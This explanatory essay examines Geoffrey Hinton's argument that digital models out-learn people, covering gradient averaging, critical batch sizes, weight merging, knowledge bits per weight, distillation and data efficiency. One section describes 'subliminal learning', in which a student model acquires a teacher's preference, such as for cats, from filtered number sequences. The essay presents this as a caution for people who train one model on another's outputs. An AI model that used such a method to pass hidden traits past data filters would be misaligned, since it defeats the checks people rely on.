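# Does learning faster and knowing more make machines more intelligent?

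## What is the claim that machines have a learning advantage?

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on artificial neural networks, argues that digital machines can learn in a way that no brain can. Many copies of one program can study different material at the same time and pool the results, so that every copy learns all of it. People have to teach one another slowly, and much of what they know is lost when they die. Hinton concludes that machines will come to know far more than people do and will probably become more intelligent too. His opponents answer that intelligence requires not only knowing a lot and learning quickly, but also learning from few examples, having new ideas, getting answers right and judging well.

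Hinton came to this view late in his career. In 2023, the release of GPT-4, the language model behind that year's version of ChatGPT, gave him what Gardels, the editor of *Noema* magazine, calls an "epiphany". He then left Google, where he had worked since 2013. In the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, an interview from the same period, he described himself as "just sounding the alarm".

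### Weights, gradients and copies

Hinton recalled in Persuasion's *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence* that for most of the last century, almost everyone in the field tried to build intelligence out of logic. A minority took the brain as their model instead. They simulated a network of many simple units on a computer and gave each connection between units a weight, a number that sets how much one unit's activity affects the next. Together, the weights hold whatever the network has learned. In WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong*, Hinton explained that a few lines of code specify the rule for changing the weights, while the weights themselves, trillions of them in the largest systems, come from the data.

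A very small network might predict taxi fares with just two weights. It multiplies the kilometres by the first weight and the minutes by the second, then adds the results. Both weights start at 1. The first journey in its data covered 3 kilometres in 4 minutes and cost 8 dollars, but the network predicts 7. To reduce the error, both weights should increase a little, the second slightly more because it multiplied the larger number. A typical step would add 0.03 to the first weight and 0.04 to the second, which raises the prediction to 7.25. This list of changes, one for each weight, is the gradient. (Mathematicians give it the opposite sign, so that it points towards more error, and then step the other way.) Training means repeating this step over a great many examples.

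Suppose the meter really charges 2 dollars a kilometre and 50 cents a minute. The step improved the guess, but it moved the per-minute weight the wrong way, from 1 to 1.04, because a single journey can't show which of the two charges the network has wrong. Finding out takes a different sort of journey, such as a crawl through heavy traffic. Now suppose a second computer runs a copy of the network, meaning another running instance with the same two weights. The copy trains on the traffic jam while the first trains on the open road, and each works out its own list of changes. The two machines then average their lists, and both end up with the same pair of weights, partly corrected by a journey that only one of them had.

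### Hinton's argument, step by step

Hinton, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the abstract of a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023, put the whole case into a couple of paragraphs. Laid out as premises and conclusions, it goes like this:

1. Engineers can run exactly the same digital model on many separate machines.
2. These copies can learn from different data at the same time.
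3. The copies can merge what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights.
4. Brains cannot do this. What a brain has learned depends on the peculiarities of that one brain, and another brain can get at it only through teaching.
5. So digital systems can acquire far more knowledge than any person.
6. So they may soon be much more intelligent than people.

The contrast between machines and brains rests on a difference in hardware. Digital computers use a lot of energy and need very precisely made chips, but the same model runs identically on any such computer and survives the loss of any one of them, so Hinton calls it immortal. An analog system, his stand-in for biology, can run on very little power by exploiting the quirks of its own hardware, but its knowledge works only in that hardware and is lost when that hardware fails. A younger system can learn to imitate the older one's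 outputs, a process Hinton calls "slow and painful".

The abstract also gives a second reason, which is that digital networks can use backpropagation, a procedure that works backwards from the error to calculate the gradient for every weight. Hinton thinks it scales much better than any learning procedure researchers have found for analog hardware. If he is right, even a digital model with no copies to share what it learns might learn better than an analog one of similar size.

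Hinton wrote that chatbots can learn thousands of times more than "any one person", which compares a machine with an individual rather than a group. The University of Manitoba's podcast *What's the Big Idea?* includes excerpts from a lecture that Hinton gave there. In it, the university's president, Michael Benarroch, recalled an image from the talk in which a thousand students each take away what they learned over the year, and the AI is all thousand of them together. A thousand graduates also have all that knowledge between them, though no single graduate has all of it. The image therefore supports an advantage over one graduate, but leaves open how a machine compares with a thousand graduates who talk to each other, write things down and specialise. Gardels, reporting on Hinton's 2024 Romanes Lecture at Oxford, wrote of "virtual omniscience", which is a much stronger claim than these premises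 support.

Hinton's more recent statements are bolder. In the Manitoba lecture he called language models "millions of times better than us at sharing what they learned". *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his guess, at a New York conference in late May 2026, that AI would become "much more intelligent than us". There he described a new route that doesn't require models to pool what they learn. A model can reason from some of its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another. The contradiction shows that something has to change, so it can serve as a training signal without any new data. Hinton therefore thinks that language models can become "hugely smarter without a lot more data". His precedent is AlphaGo, the Go program that began by imitating expert moves and overtook the experts once it generated its own training games.

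This argument differs from the 2023 one, which was that machines have an advantage because they can get through more data than any person could. It's also harder to assess. A program can check its own attempts in Go, where the rules determine who has won, and in mathematics, where a proof is either valid or not. Elsewhere, a contradiction shows that at least one of two beliefs is false, but not which one, so a model could drop the true belief and become more consistent but less correct. Hinton may well be right that the method will carry over from mathematics to the rest of language, but that is a forecast, and the copying argument doesn't support it.

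Hinton's timetable has also changed. In New York he expected AI to surpass the best mathematicians within a decade and match Einstein in about twenty years. Later in 2026 he attended lectures by Paul Christiano, an AI risk researcher. According to Albeu's *Geoffrey Hinton paralajmëron*, an Albanian news report, Hinton said afterwards that he used to estimate ten years until systems were much smarter than people, but Christiano was now saying eighteen months, which frightened him.

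### Four quantities that the debate runs together

"Machines learn faster" can mean several things, as an example from school shows. Thirty pupils have to master a history book of thirty chapters. Each studies a different chapter in the evening and photocopies their notes for everybody the next morning. They need to read a chapter five times to write good notes. Mira, at another school, studies the same book alone. She also studies one chapter an evening, but she masters it after a single reading.

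| Quantity | What it measures | The class | Mira |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer speed | How fast one learner can pass on what it knows to another | A minute per chapter at the photocopier | An hour per chapter, explaining aloud |
| Throughput | How much experience a learner, or a group of copies, takes in per unit of time | 30 readings an evening | 1 reading an evening |
| Data efficiency | How much is learned from a given amount of experience | 1 chapter from 5 readings | 1 chapter from 1 reading |
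| Stock of knowledge | What a learner has retained and can use | 30 chapters after five evenings | 5 chapters after five evenings |

Mira is five times as efficient, but by the end of the week she knows a sixth as much. Which of them is the better learner depends on whether we compare the table's row for efficiency or its row for total knowledge.

The ranking can reverse on a different task. If the teacher gives a lesson once, to everyone, and the thirty pupils have identical minds, as copies of a model do, their notes will all be the same and sharing them will add nothing. Mira will understand the lesson, while the class will understand only about a fifth of it. Pooling helps when there is plenty of varied material to divide up, but when experience is scarce or the same for everyone, the more efficient learner does better.

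Comparing merged weights to photocopied notes understates the machines' advantage in one respect. A pupil still has to read the notes and may misread them, but a copy of a model that receives merged weights has nothing further to study, because it uses those weights directly to produce its answers.

Hinton's statements fall in different rows. "Millions of times better" at sharing is a claim about transfer speed. Thousands of copies with thousands of datasets is a claim about throughput, and "thousands of times more than any one person" describes the resulting stock of knowledge. The two figures, millions and thousands, don't contradict each other, because faster transfer doesn't increase the stock of knowledge in proportion. The 2023 abstract contains no claim about data efficiency. The idea of learning from contradictions comes closest, because it would get more out of data the model already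 has.

### From knowing more to being more intelligent

In a single sentence of the abstract, Hinton wrote that digital computation is "probably far better at acquiring knowledge" and "may soon be much more intelligent than us". He gave no separate argument for the second claim, and the step from knowledge to intelligence is the one in dispute. A critic can accept every premise about copying and merging, and accept that machines have an enormous stock of knowledge, but still deny that greater intelligence follows.

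The best case against the view that knowing more makes machines more intelligent begins with the fact that stored knowledge doesn't include ideas nobody has had yet. An astronomer of the 1680s could have known every recorded position of every planet and still not have had the law of gravity, because the law wasn't in the records and someone had to think of it. At a public lecture in Toronto, the audience raised this objection with Hinton by asking whether AI could come up with the law of gravity if nobody had yet devised it (University of Toronto, 2023).

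Knowing a great deal doesn't by itself include knowing the limits of one's knowledge. David Gerhard, the head of computer science at Manitoba, says on the podcast that pupils with calculators still need arithmetic because they have to notice when a result looks wrong. He also describes a general whose AI adviser, a better strategist than he is, tells him that winning the war requires bombing a village full of children. Even if everything the adviser knows is correct, the general still has to decide whether to bomb the village. That decision calls for wisdom, and more facts about strategy won't make it for him.

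Hinton would accept part of this. He said in New York that "There's a lot more to a being than intelligence", and his warnings assume that a machine could be brilliant and still not care about people. So a critic who points out that knowledge doesn't bring wisdom disagrees with him only if intelligence includes wisdom. The objections about new ideas and reliable answers are more damaging, because nearly everyone counts these as part of intelligence.

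Unlike a library, however, a language model uses the knowledge it holds. Gerhard finds that current systems are no smarter than he is in his own field and "much smarter than I am about everything else". That judgement is about breadth, so it mostly reflects how much the systems know. But he adds that a system with such breadth can draw connections between fields that people may never have thought to connect. If this happens often, and the connections prove correct and new, then having more knowledge does begin to amount to a kind of intelligence. Experiments are needed to find out whether systems make such connections often enough.

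The claim that machines have a learning advantage is often confused with the question of whether they are conscious. Hinton told Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI* in June 2026 that he believes today's models are already conscious. The writer Ted Chiang has argued that this is like mistaking a convincing deepfake for the real thing. The learning argument doesn't depend on who is right, because a machine could out-learn everyone without being conscious, or be conscious and learn slowly.

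Hinton is the leading voice for the claim that machines will overtake people. He says his fellow Nobel laureate Demis Hassabis agrees with him on the narrower point that language models can improve greatly without much more data. Gerhard takes a middle position, impressed by the machines' breadth but wary of handing decisions over to them. In reply to Hinton's New York talk, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said that language models produce "interactive fiction" by predicting the words of real beings. In Lichtenberg's summary, Marcus also said that people build a mental model through lived experience, while the machine memorises the internet. Marcus cited Pope Leo XIV in support, who had said that week that true comprehension comes from experience and not from approximating text.

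## How do machines pass knowledge to one another, and how fast?

Hinton claims that language models share what they learn millions of times better than people do. He is referring to one method, in which copies of a model merge the changes to their weights. Engineers can also copy a finished set of weights to another machine, train one model to reproduce another's outputs (distillation), or let models write text for one another to read. Text works between almost any two models but carries far less information than the fastest methods, which require the models to be nearly identical.

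### Averaging gradients during training

A network in training usually changes its weights once per batch of examples. The computer calculates the gradient for each example in the batch, then averages these gradients to decide how to change the weights. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) defines the batch gradient as this average. Since an average can be calculated in pieces, several machines can share the work of one batch.

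The taxi network from the previous section shows this even with a single weight, the price per kilometre. Suppose the true price is 2 dollars and the weight starts at 1. After each journey, the suggested change to the weight is the shortfall in the predicted fare multiplied by the distance. A 3-kilometre journey costs 6 dollars and the network predicts 3, so the suggested change is 3 × 3 = 9. Now suppose two copies of the network train on two journeys each.

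| Learner | Journeys | Suggested changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | 1 km and 2 km | 1 and 4 | 2.5 |
| Copy B | 3 km and 4 km | 9 and 16 | 12.5 |
| One machine with all the data | 1, 2, 3 and 4 km | 1, 4, 9 and 16 | 7.5 |

The average of 2.5 and 12.5 is also 7.5. If the network moves by a tenth of the average, both copies end up with a weight of 1.75, and so does the machine that saw all four journeys. The same holds for a trillion weights, because the machines average each weight's change separately. (If one copy has more examples than the other, its average has to count for more.)

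The match is exact only if the copies merge after every step. If each copy takes two steps alone before they average their weights, copy A reaches 1.44 and copy B reaches 1.94, and their average is 1.69. The machine with all the data would have reached 1.94. The copies in this tiny network would still reach 2 eventually, but in a large network their weights may drift so far apart that averaging ruins both copies.

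Merging after every step takes a lot of communication. *Large Scale Distributed Neural Network Training Through Online Distillation* (Anil, Pereyra and colleagues, 2018), which Hinton co-wrote, points out that each machine has to send and receive an amount of data proportional to the size of the whole model each time. For a trillion weights at 16 bits each, that is about 2 terabytes. Each machine can instead send its gradient as soon as it's ready, without waiting for the rest, but by the time the gradient arrives, the weights it was computed from have changed. Anil's team tried this with 32 and 128 machines and found it very hard to keep training stable when there were many of them.

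### How many copies are worth having

Even with perfect communication, each extra copy helps less than the one before. The gradient from a single journey is a noisy estimate of how the weights should change, and averaging over more journeys removes some of the noise. Once the average points in nearly the right direction, more journeys change it little, and the network still takes only one step.

McCandlish and colleagues measured how quickly the benefit runs out. Their equations reduce to a short formula:

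steps needed = minimum steps × (1 + critical batch / batch)

The minimum number of steps is the number that training would take with an unlimited batch. The critical batch is the size at which training takes twice that many steps. The same equations give the number of examples the machines have to process as the minimum number of examples × (1 + batch / critical batch).

| Batch, relative to the critical batch | Steps, relative to the minimum | Examples, relative to the minimum |
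|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 101 |

If each copy's share of the batch stays the same, increasing the batch from a tenth of the critical size to the critical size takes ten times as many copies and makes learning 5.5 times as fast. The next tenfold increase makes it only 1.8 times as fast. No matter how many copies are added, learning can never be more than twice as fast as at the critical batch size.

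The critical batch varies widely between tasks. McCandlish and colleagues found that it ranged from 20 images, for a small network that learned to compress pictures of house numbers, to at least 10 million observations, for a system that played the team video game Dota 2. They expected harder tasks to have larger critical batches because the individual examples have less in common. The critical batch also tended to grow tenfold or more during training. Both patterns support Hinton's case, since they mean that copies are most useful on hard tasks and later in training.

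Later work has revised earlier findings for language models. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models with between 85 million and 1.2 billion weights. They defined the critical batch more strictly, as the batch size at which training takes 20% more steps than it would if every extra example were fully useful. The critical batch grew with the amount of training data but hardly at all with model size. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives their result as the formula B = 22.91 × D^0.47, where B is the critical batch and D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words).

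For a trillion tokens of training data, the formula gives a critical batch of about 10 million tokens, though this is an extrapolation, as the paper applied the formula to runs of at most 152 billion tokens. A hundred times as much data raises the critical batch only about 8.7 times. So a model trained on a hundred times as much data can make efficient use of about nine times as many copies, but its training still takes over eleven times as many steps, one after another.

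*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured the critical batch more directly. The researchers took saved versions of two open language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, restarted training from each with different batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that did no harm. That size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. About a thousand copies, the number of students in the image from Hinton's Manitoba lecture, would reach that level if each handled four documents per step.

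They also found that the gradient noise scale, which McCandlish and colleagues had proposed for predicting the critical batch size, underestimates it by several orders of magnitude. This correction raises the limit but doesn't remove it. A thousand copies can be very useful in training one model, but a million would mostly repeat one another's work.

### Copying and averaging finished weights

A trained model's weights are a file that any suitable machine can load and use at once, whereas the connection weights in a brain "cannot easily be copied", as Hinton wrote in *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network* (2021).

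But copying replaces whatever the receiving machine had learned before. To make one model that knows what two models have learned separately, somebody has to combine their weights, and simple averaging often fails. For example, two networks that calculate taxi fares might each pass their inputs through two intermediate units. In the first network, unit A carries the kilometres and multiplies them by 2, while unit B carries the minutes and multiplies them by 0.5. In the second, the roles of A and B are reversed. Both networks give the correct fare of 12 dollars for a journey of 1 kilometre and 20 minutes. If we average their weights, each unit carries a half-and-half mixture of kilometres and minutes and multiplies it by 1.25. The averaged network gives a fare of 26.25 dollars, because the two original networks stored the same knowledge in different places.

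Training a large network can produce any of a vast number of such arrangements. Anil and colleagues therefore concluded that averaging gradients makes no sense unless the models are "extremely similar". The same reasoning applies to averaging the weights of trained models.

*On Defining Neural Averaging* (Lee and Ngo, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which averaged models kept most of their accuracy if they had shared part of their training. For example, engineers can take one general model, train several versions of it on different data and then average the versions. Lee and Ngo also tried a more elaborate method that treats the differences between finished models as if they were gradients and takes a series of steps along them. In their tests on image classifiers, the merged model did better than any of the individual models or a plain average, especially on unfamiliar kinds of data.

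The pooling in Hinton's argument works among models that began as copies of the same model. Two companies that trained their models separately couldn't pool what the models learned by averaging their weights. If the designs differ, the weights don't even correspond one to one.

### How much knowledge the weights carry

A computer network can transmit a model's weights far faster than human speech could. A trillion weights at 16 bits each make 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, found that people speaking different languages convey information at about the same average rate, 39 bits per second. Saying the weights aloud at that rate would take about 13,000 years. A network link that carries 100 billion bits per second would deliver them in under three minutes. Even a link a thousand times slower would be about 2.6 million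 times as fast as speech, which is in line with Hinton's "millions".

But these bits measure how much data is sent, not how much knowledge it contains. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, so naming one of 200 equally likely cities takes about 7.6 bits. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) used bits to measure how much a language model can know. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject, an employer and a place of work, and trained models on their biographies. Because they chose every fact at random, they could calculate how many bits a model must have stored to answer as accurately as it did.

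Allen-Zhu and Li found that models store about 2 bits of knowledge per weight, across many sizes and shapes. At that rate, a trillion weights would hold 2 × 10^12 bits of knowledge, an eighth of the size of the file that stores the weights. Some of the rest of the file is unnecessary, because the models lost no knowledge when Allen-Zhu and Li reduced the precision of the weights to 8 bits each. At 4 bits each, the knowledge stored fell to 0.7 bits per weight.

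Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure by a different method. They trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns, so a model could predict a string better than chance only by storing some of it. They kept enlarging the set of strings until the total stored stopped rising. The models stored about 3.6 bits per weight, and increasing the precision of the weights from 16 bits to 32 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two estimates into a range of 2 to 4 bits.

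The two figures measure somewhat different things, though. The 2-bit figure covers facts that a model can use to answer questions, while the 3.6-bit figure covers anything that helps it reproduce its data. The result also depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 bits per weight in a similar experiment that used random labels. The largest model in the table behind the 3.6-bit figure had fewer than 7 million weights, so applying that figure to a trillion weights is a long extrapolation.

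At 2 to 3.6 bits per weight, the recital would take between 1,600 and 2,900 years instead of 13,000. This corrects only the machine's side of the comparison, because the 39 bits per second of speech aren't all knowledge either. *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a summary from CNRS, the French national research organisation, explains that the figure measures how hard it is to guess the next syllable. A speaker who rephrases a familiar fact still produces many bits but tells the listener nothing new.

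Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge in about 20.5 billion words, or less than 0.7 bits per word. A person speaking such prose at 150 words a minute would convey at most 1.7 bits of knowledge per second and would need at least 37,000 years to convey 2 × 10^12 bits. The estimate is very rough, but it suggests that correcting the figures for both humans and machines doesn't reduce the machines' advantage.

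Real models probably hold less than the experiments suggest. For Allen-Zhu and Li's models to store 2 bits per weight, each fact had to appear 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, they stored only 1 bit. When seven-eighths of the training text was useless, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the useless text. Marking the useful passages, much as a web address marks a page from Wikipedia, raised that to half. These results concern how much a model learns from each example, which is separate from how fast it can pass that knowledge on.

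A more basic problem with the comparison is that nobody needs to recite a trillion weights to share a fact. One sentence is enough to tell someone that a bridge is closed. Copying weights works very well for transferring everything a model has learned at once, but it is useless for transferring only the fact about the bridge, because that fact has no address in the file that a sender could look up.

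### Distillation

When two models are too different to merge, one can still learn from the other's answers. A model that predicts the next word gives a probability to every word it knows. Ordinary training uses only the word that actually came next. In distillation, a student model also tries to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives. Anil and colleagues add the two errors together. For one prediction, with p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, the loss that training tries to reduce is:

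loss = −log q(correct word) − Σ p(word) × log q(word)

The sum runs over every word in the vocabulary. Suppose the text reads "The capital of Australia is" and the teacher gives 0.90 to Canberra, 0.08 to Sydney and 0.02 to Melbourne. A student that gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has a distillation error of 0.75, using natural logarithms. The error reaches its minimum, 0.38, when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The correct word alone would teach the student that the answer is Canberra, but the teacher's probabilities also teach it that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne. In Anil's experiments, the vocabulary had 24,006 entries, so the student received that many numbers to learn from for every word of text.

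This works between models with different weights because an output, such as the probability of "Canberra", means the same thing in both, even though an internal unit, such as unit 47, may have an entirely different function in each.

Hinton called this process "slow and painful" in analog systems, but it can be quick in digital models. Anil's team trained a language model on web text and found that using 256 processors instead of 128 brought no further improvement. They then split 256 processors into two groups, gave each group its own model and its own share of the text, and had each model learn from the other's predictions as well as from the text. This method, which they call codistillation, reached the best result of the 128-processor run in half as many steps.

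The models might have improved because they were exchanging knowledge, or simply because matching another model's predictions makes training smoother. To separate the two explanations, the team gave both groups the same text. Most of the gain disappeared, so the models must have been passing on information about text that only one of them had seen. This exchange needed far less communication than merging gradients does. The groups swapped saved weights only once every 50 steps, to calculate each other's predictions, and did almost as well when they swapped less often.

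Distillation therefore avoids part of the limit on useful copies. The experiment used only two models, so it doesn't show that a thousand could teach one another as well. A student also learns only what the chosen examples bring out. If none of them is about chess, there's no reason to expect the student to learn what the teacher knows about chess.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues reported a strange exception in 2025. They found that a model could pick up a teacher's quirks from data unrelated to them, and called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They tell a model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and train another copy of the model on 10,000 of the rest. When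 asked for its favourite animal, this student sometimes says cat.

Nobody knows for certain how the numbers carry the preference. Nief and colleagues describe a hypothesis, which they attribute to Zur and colleagues, that a model's weights link unrelated words and numbers, so making "cat" more likely also makes certain digits more likely. A student model that learns to produce those digits then becomes more likely to produce "cat" as well. If this is right, the effect should be strongest between models with the same starting weights, because a model with different starting weights would link those digits to something else.

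Nief and colleagues found that the effect was real but depended heavily on how they trained the model. Most of their experiments used LoRA, a training method that takes less computation, leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small addition to them. A setting called the rank determines the size of that addition. The original model named wolves in about 9% of its answers. After training on numbers generated by a model that favored wolves, it named them in 9% of answers at rank 4, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

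Transfer also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's question. The 50% figure was for a student trained and tested with the same system prompt. Without a system prompt in the test, the figure fell to 13%. Dolphins did not transfer at any rank, and Llama 3.1, one of the three model families tested, showed no effect.

The title of their paper may slightly overstate the case. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and nobody outside the company can check whether LoRA causes it there too, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service trains them. But changing the system prompt can nearly eliminate the effect, so it is unlikely to add much to what machines know. It matters more as a warning to anyone who trains one model on another's outputs, since removing every mention of a trait from the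 data doesn't guarantee that the second model won't acquire it.

### Text, notes and skill files

Models can also pass on knowledge in writing. A model's weights are usually frozen once it is in public use, but one copy can still leave a note about what it found out. Another copy can then read the note as part of its input and act on it, which is called in-context learning. Developers also keep skill files, which are instructions for a particular kind of task, such as filling in a company's expense forms. An agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with software tools, loads the file when it needs it.

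Text carries far less data than weights. A page of 500 words takes up about 24,000 bits, so a trillion weights at 16 bits each take up as much storage as 670 million pages. But a message's size is a poor guide to its value. Suppose an agent spends an hour finding out that a program keeps failing because the server's clock is five minutes fast. If it writes this down in a sentence, every other copy of the agent that reads it saves an hour. Each copy needs to read the sentence only once, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's models had to be trained on a fact many times before it was reliably stored in their weights.

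Written notes have the same drawbacks for machines as for people. A writer can pass on only what it can put into words, somebody has to decide what is worth recording, and a mistaken note misleads everyone who trusts it. Models also face two problems that human readers mostly avoid. A model with frozen weights doesn't remember a note afterwards, so it has to read it again for every new task, and a large collection of notes leaves less room in the input for the task itself.

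On the other hand, text doesn't require the reader to have the same weights as the writer. A model from one company can use notes written by another company's model, and so can the engineer who looks after the server. An expert can also correct a skill file with a text editor, which is much easier than finding and fixing a factual error among a trillion weights. Machines can read and write faster than people can, and many copies can read the same note at once, but text doesn't give them a private channel as merged weights do, because people can read it too.

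## How much do machines learn from each experience?

Copies of a model can quickly share what they learn, but each copy first has to learn something. In 2023 Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Cambridge, objected to Hinton that ten thousand lessons in parallel help little if each one teaches a machine far less than it would teach a person. His example was a rule about word order. An English speaker who is told once that the verb comes last in an invented language can immediately say "The dog the cat chased". A network that adjusts its weights in small steps, like the taxi network, needs many example sentences before its predictions change that much.

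### The break-even point

Running many copies of a machine can make up for each copy learning less from an experience than a person does. Let N be the number of copies and e their data efficiency relative to a person's. If e is 1/1,000, a copy needs a thousand examples to learn what a person learns from one. As long as every copy has different experiences, at the same pace as a person, N copies together learn as much as N × e people, so matching one person takes 1/e copies.

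| Relative efficiency (e) | 10,000 copies learn like | Copies needed to match one person |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 100 people | 100 |
| 1/1,000 | 10 people | 1,000 |
| 1/10,000 | 1 person | 10,000 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 0.01 person | 1,000,000 |

The formula is slightly too favorable to the copies because it assumes that they never duplicate one another's work. At the critical batch size, where training takes twice the minimum number of examples, the figures in the middle column halve. But e matters far more, and estimates of it differ by a factor of a thousand.

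### Words heard and words read

Most estimates start from how much language children and machines need. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) write in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that children can acquire language from less than 100 million words. Large language models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as much and still do worse than people on many tests. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay on a Wellesley College website, estimates a similar upper limit for children. A child who heard a hundred words a minute for twelve hours a day would hear 105 million words by the age of four, and the essay calls even that rate ludicrously high.

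Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, estimated a much bigger gap in June 2026. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he assumes that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million tokens by adulthood. The leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. He calls the difference "close to a million fold", and in a follow-up, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he puts models' efficiency during training at one-millionth of a human's. The figure is rough. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times a person's share and 100 trillion is 500,000 times, so a million-fold gap would take 200 trillion. Patel also gives a range of thousands to millions.

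A bigger problem is that this ratio compares only how much models and people take in, not how much they learn. A model that has read 100 trillion tokens knows far more than one adult, including many languages and much of what is in medical and legal textbooks. If Hinton is right that chatbots learn thousands of times more than any one person, a model that reads 500,000 times as much as a person might learn 2,000 times as much. It would then get 1/250 as much from each word, which is far more than a millionth. This correction may be too generous to models, because nobody has a good way to count everything a person knows, and models are best at collecting facts from text.

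Patel also considers the objection that evolution gave people a head start comparable to a model's training. He replies that the genome, at about 3 gigabytes, is much too small to hold the weights of a leading model, which take up terabytes. (The genome's three billion letters, at two bits each, actually come to less than one gigabyte, which strengthens his point.) He accepts that a small genome could still specify a very good way of learning, but the brain would then have to learn most of its knowledge within one lifetime.

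The other objection is that children also learn from their senses, which might add tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. Patel points out that blind people and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. This makes it unlikely that any one sense explains the gap, but the senses a person does have could still explain it together.

His figures also show that the break-even formula leaves out how much faster a computer can read than a person. Suppose a training run gets through 100 trillion tokens in 90 days, more than 36 million times the roughly 2.7 million a person takes in over the same period. Even at one-millionth of human efficiency, the run would learn as much as about 36 people. Reading speed can therefore make up for very poor efficiency when machines learn from text, but not when 10,000 robots have to wait for real objects to fall.

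Comparisons of how much people and machines learn from driving depend heavily on what counts as experience. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* compares the 50 supervised hours that its writer needed for a Florida licence with the 200 million miles that Waymo's self-driving system has travelled, plus billions in simulation. At 30 miles an hour, a learner would cover 1,500 miles in 50 hours, so Waymo has driven more than 130,000 times as far. But a sixteen-year-old has also spent over 90,000 waking hours finding out how objects and people move. At the same speed, Waymo's real driving amounts to about 70 times as many hours as that, or more than a thousand times as many if three billion simulated miles are included. Waymo's total also keeps growing as its cars carry passengers, so it may not have needed all those miles to learn to drive.

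### Giving a model a child's share of words

A fairer test is to give a model about as much language as a child gets and see what it learns. Researchers have done this every year since 2023 in the BabyLM Challenge. The main track allows 100 million words of training text and a smaller one allows 10 million. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) also describes a limit of about ten passes through the text.

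One of the challenge's main tests, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) collects the scores from earlier years. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) gives the best English score on the 2026 leaderboard as of 6 May.

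| Learner | Words of text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| MiniBERTa, an earlier model | 1 million | 59% |
| MiniBERTa | 10 million | 73% |
| MiniBERTa | 100 million | 80% |
| ELC-BERT, 2023 winner | 100 million | 85% |
| GPT-BERT, 2024 winner | 100 million | 86% |
| Simple Diffusion, 2025 winner on language tasks | 100 million | 77% |
| Best English entry by 6 May 2026 | about 100 million | 81% |
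| Individual adults | | about 90% |

According to Bazin and colleagues, children process grammar much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing some 50 million words. The best models come fairly close with twice as many, so the gap for common grammar is far smaller than a millionfold. The models have the advantage of reading the same text several times, while a child hears most sentences once. Two-thirds of GPT-BERT's text also came from outside the standard collection, including some from Cosmopedia, which another language model wrote.

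Later winners haven't improved on GPT-BERT in the main track. When Charpentier and colleagues retrained it under the 2025 limit, its best version averaged 63.0 across the language tasks, against 58.4 for that year's winner. More text brings diminishing returns. MiniBERTa gained 14 points when its training text grew from 1 million to 10 million words, but only 7 from the next 90 million.

Models do much worse on the kind of word order Huszár had in mind. To turn "The boy who can swim is tired" into a question, an English speaker moves "is" to the front and leaves "can" in place. A learner that moved the first auxiliary verb instead would say "Can the boy who swim is tired?" Bazin and colleagues cite an experiment by Yedetore and colleagues, who trained two kinds of network on 9.6 million words from transcripts of conversations with children. One kind preferred the correct rule in only 26%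 of cases, and the other in only 15%. On a separate test of grammar that linguists consider hard to learn from examples, a model scored 65% after training on 10 million words and 69% after 50 million.

Language models trained on so little text also learn very little about the world. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) compares three models from the 10-million-word track, and all three scored between 49% and 51% on a test of everyday knowledge, about what they would get by guessing. By contrast, a typical five-year-old knows everyday facts such as that a dropped cup falls down.

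### Learning a rule from the input

Huszár's example is less of a problem for machines now than in 2023. Leading language models can usually apply a new word-order rule as soon as it appears in their input. They have also become much better at puzzles such as ARC-AGI, which require working out a rule from a few examples. In-context learning therefore answers the objection for rules that can be stated in a sentence or two.

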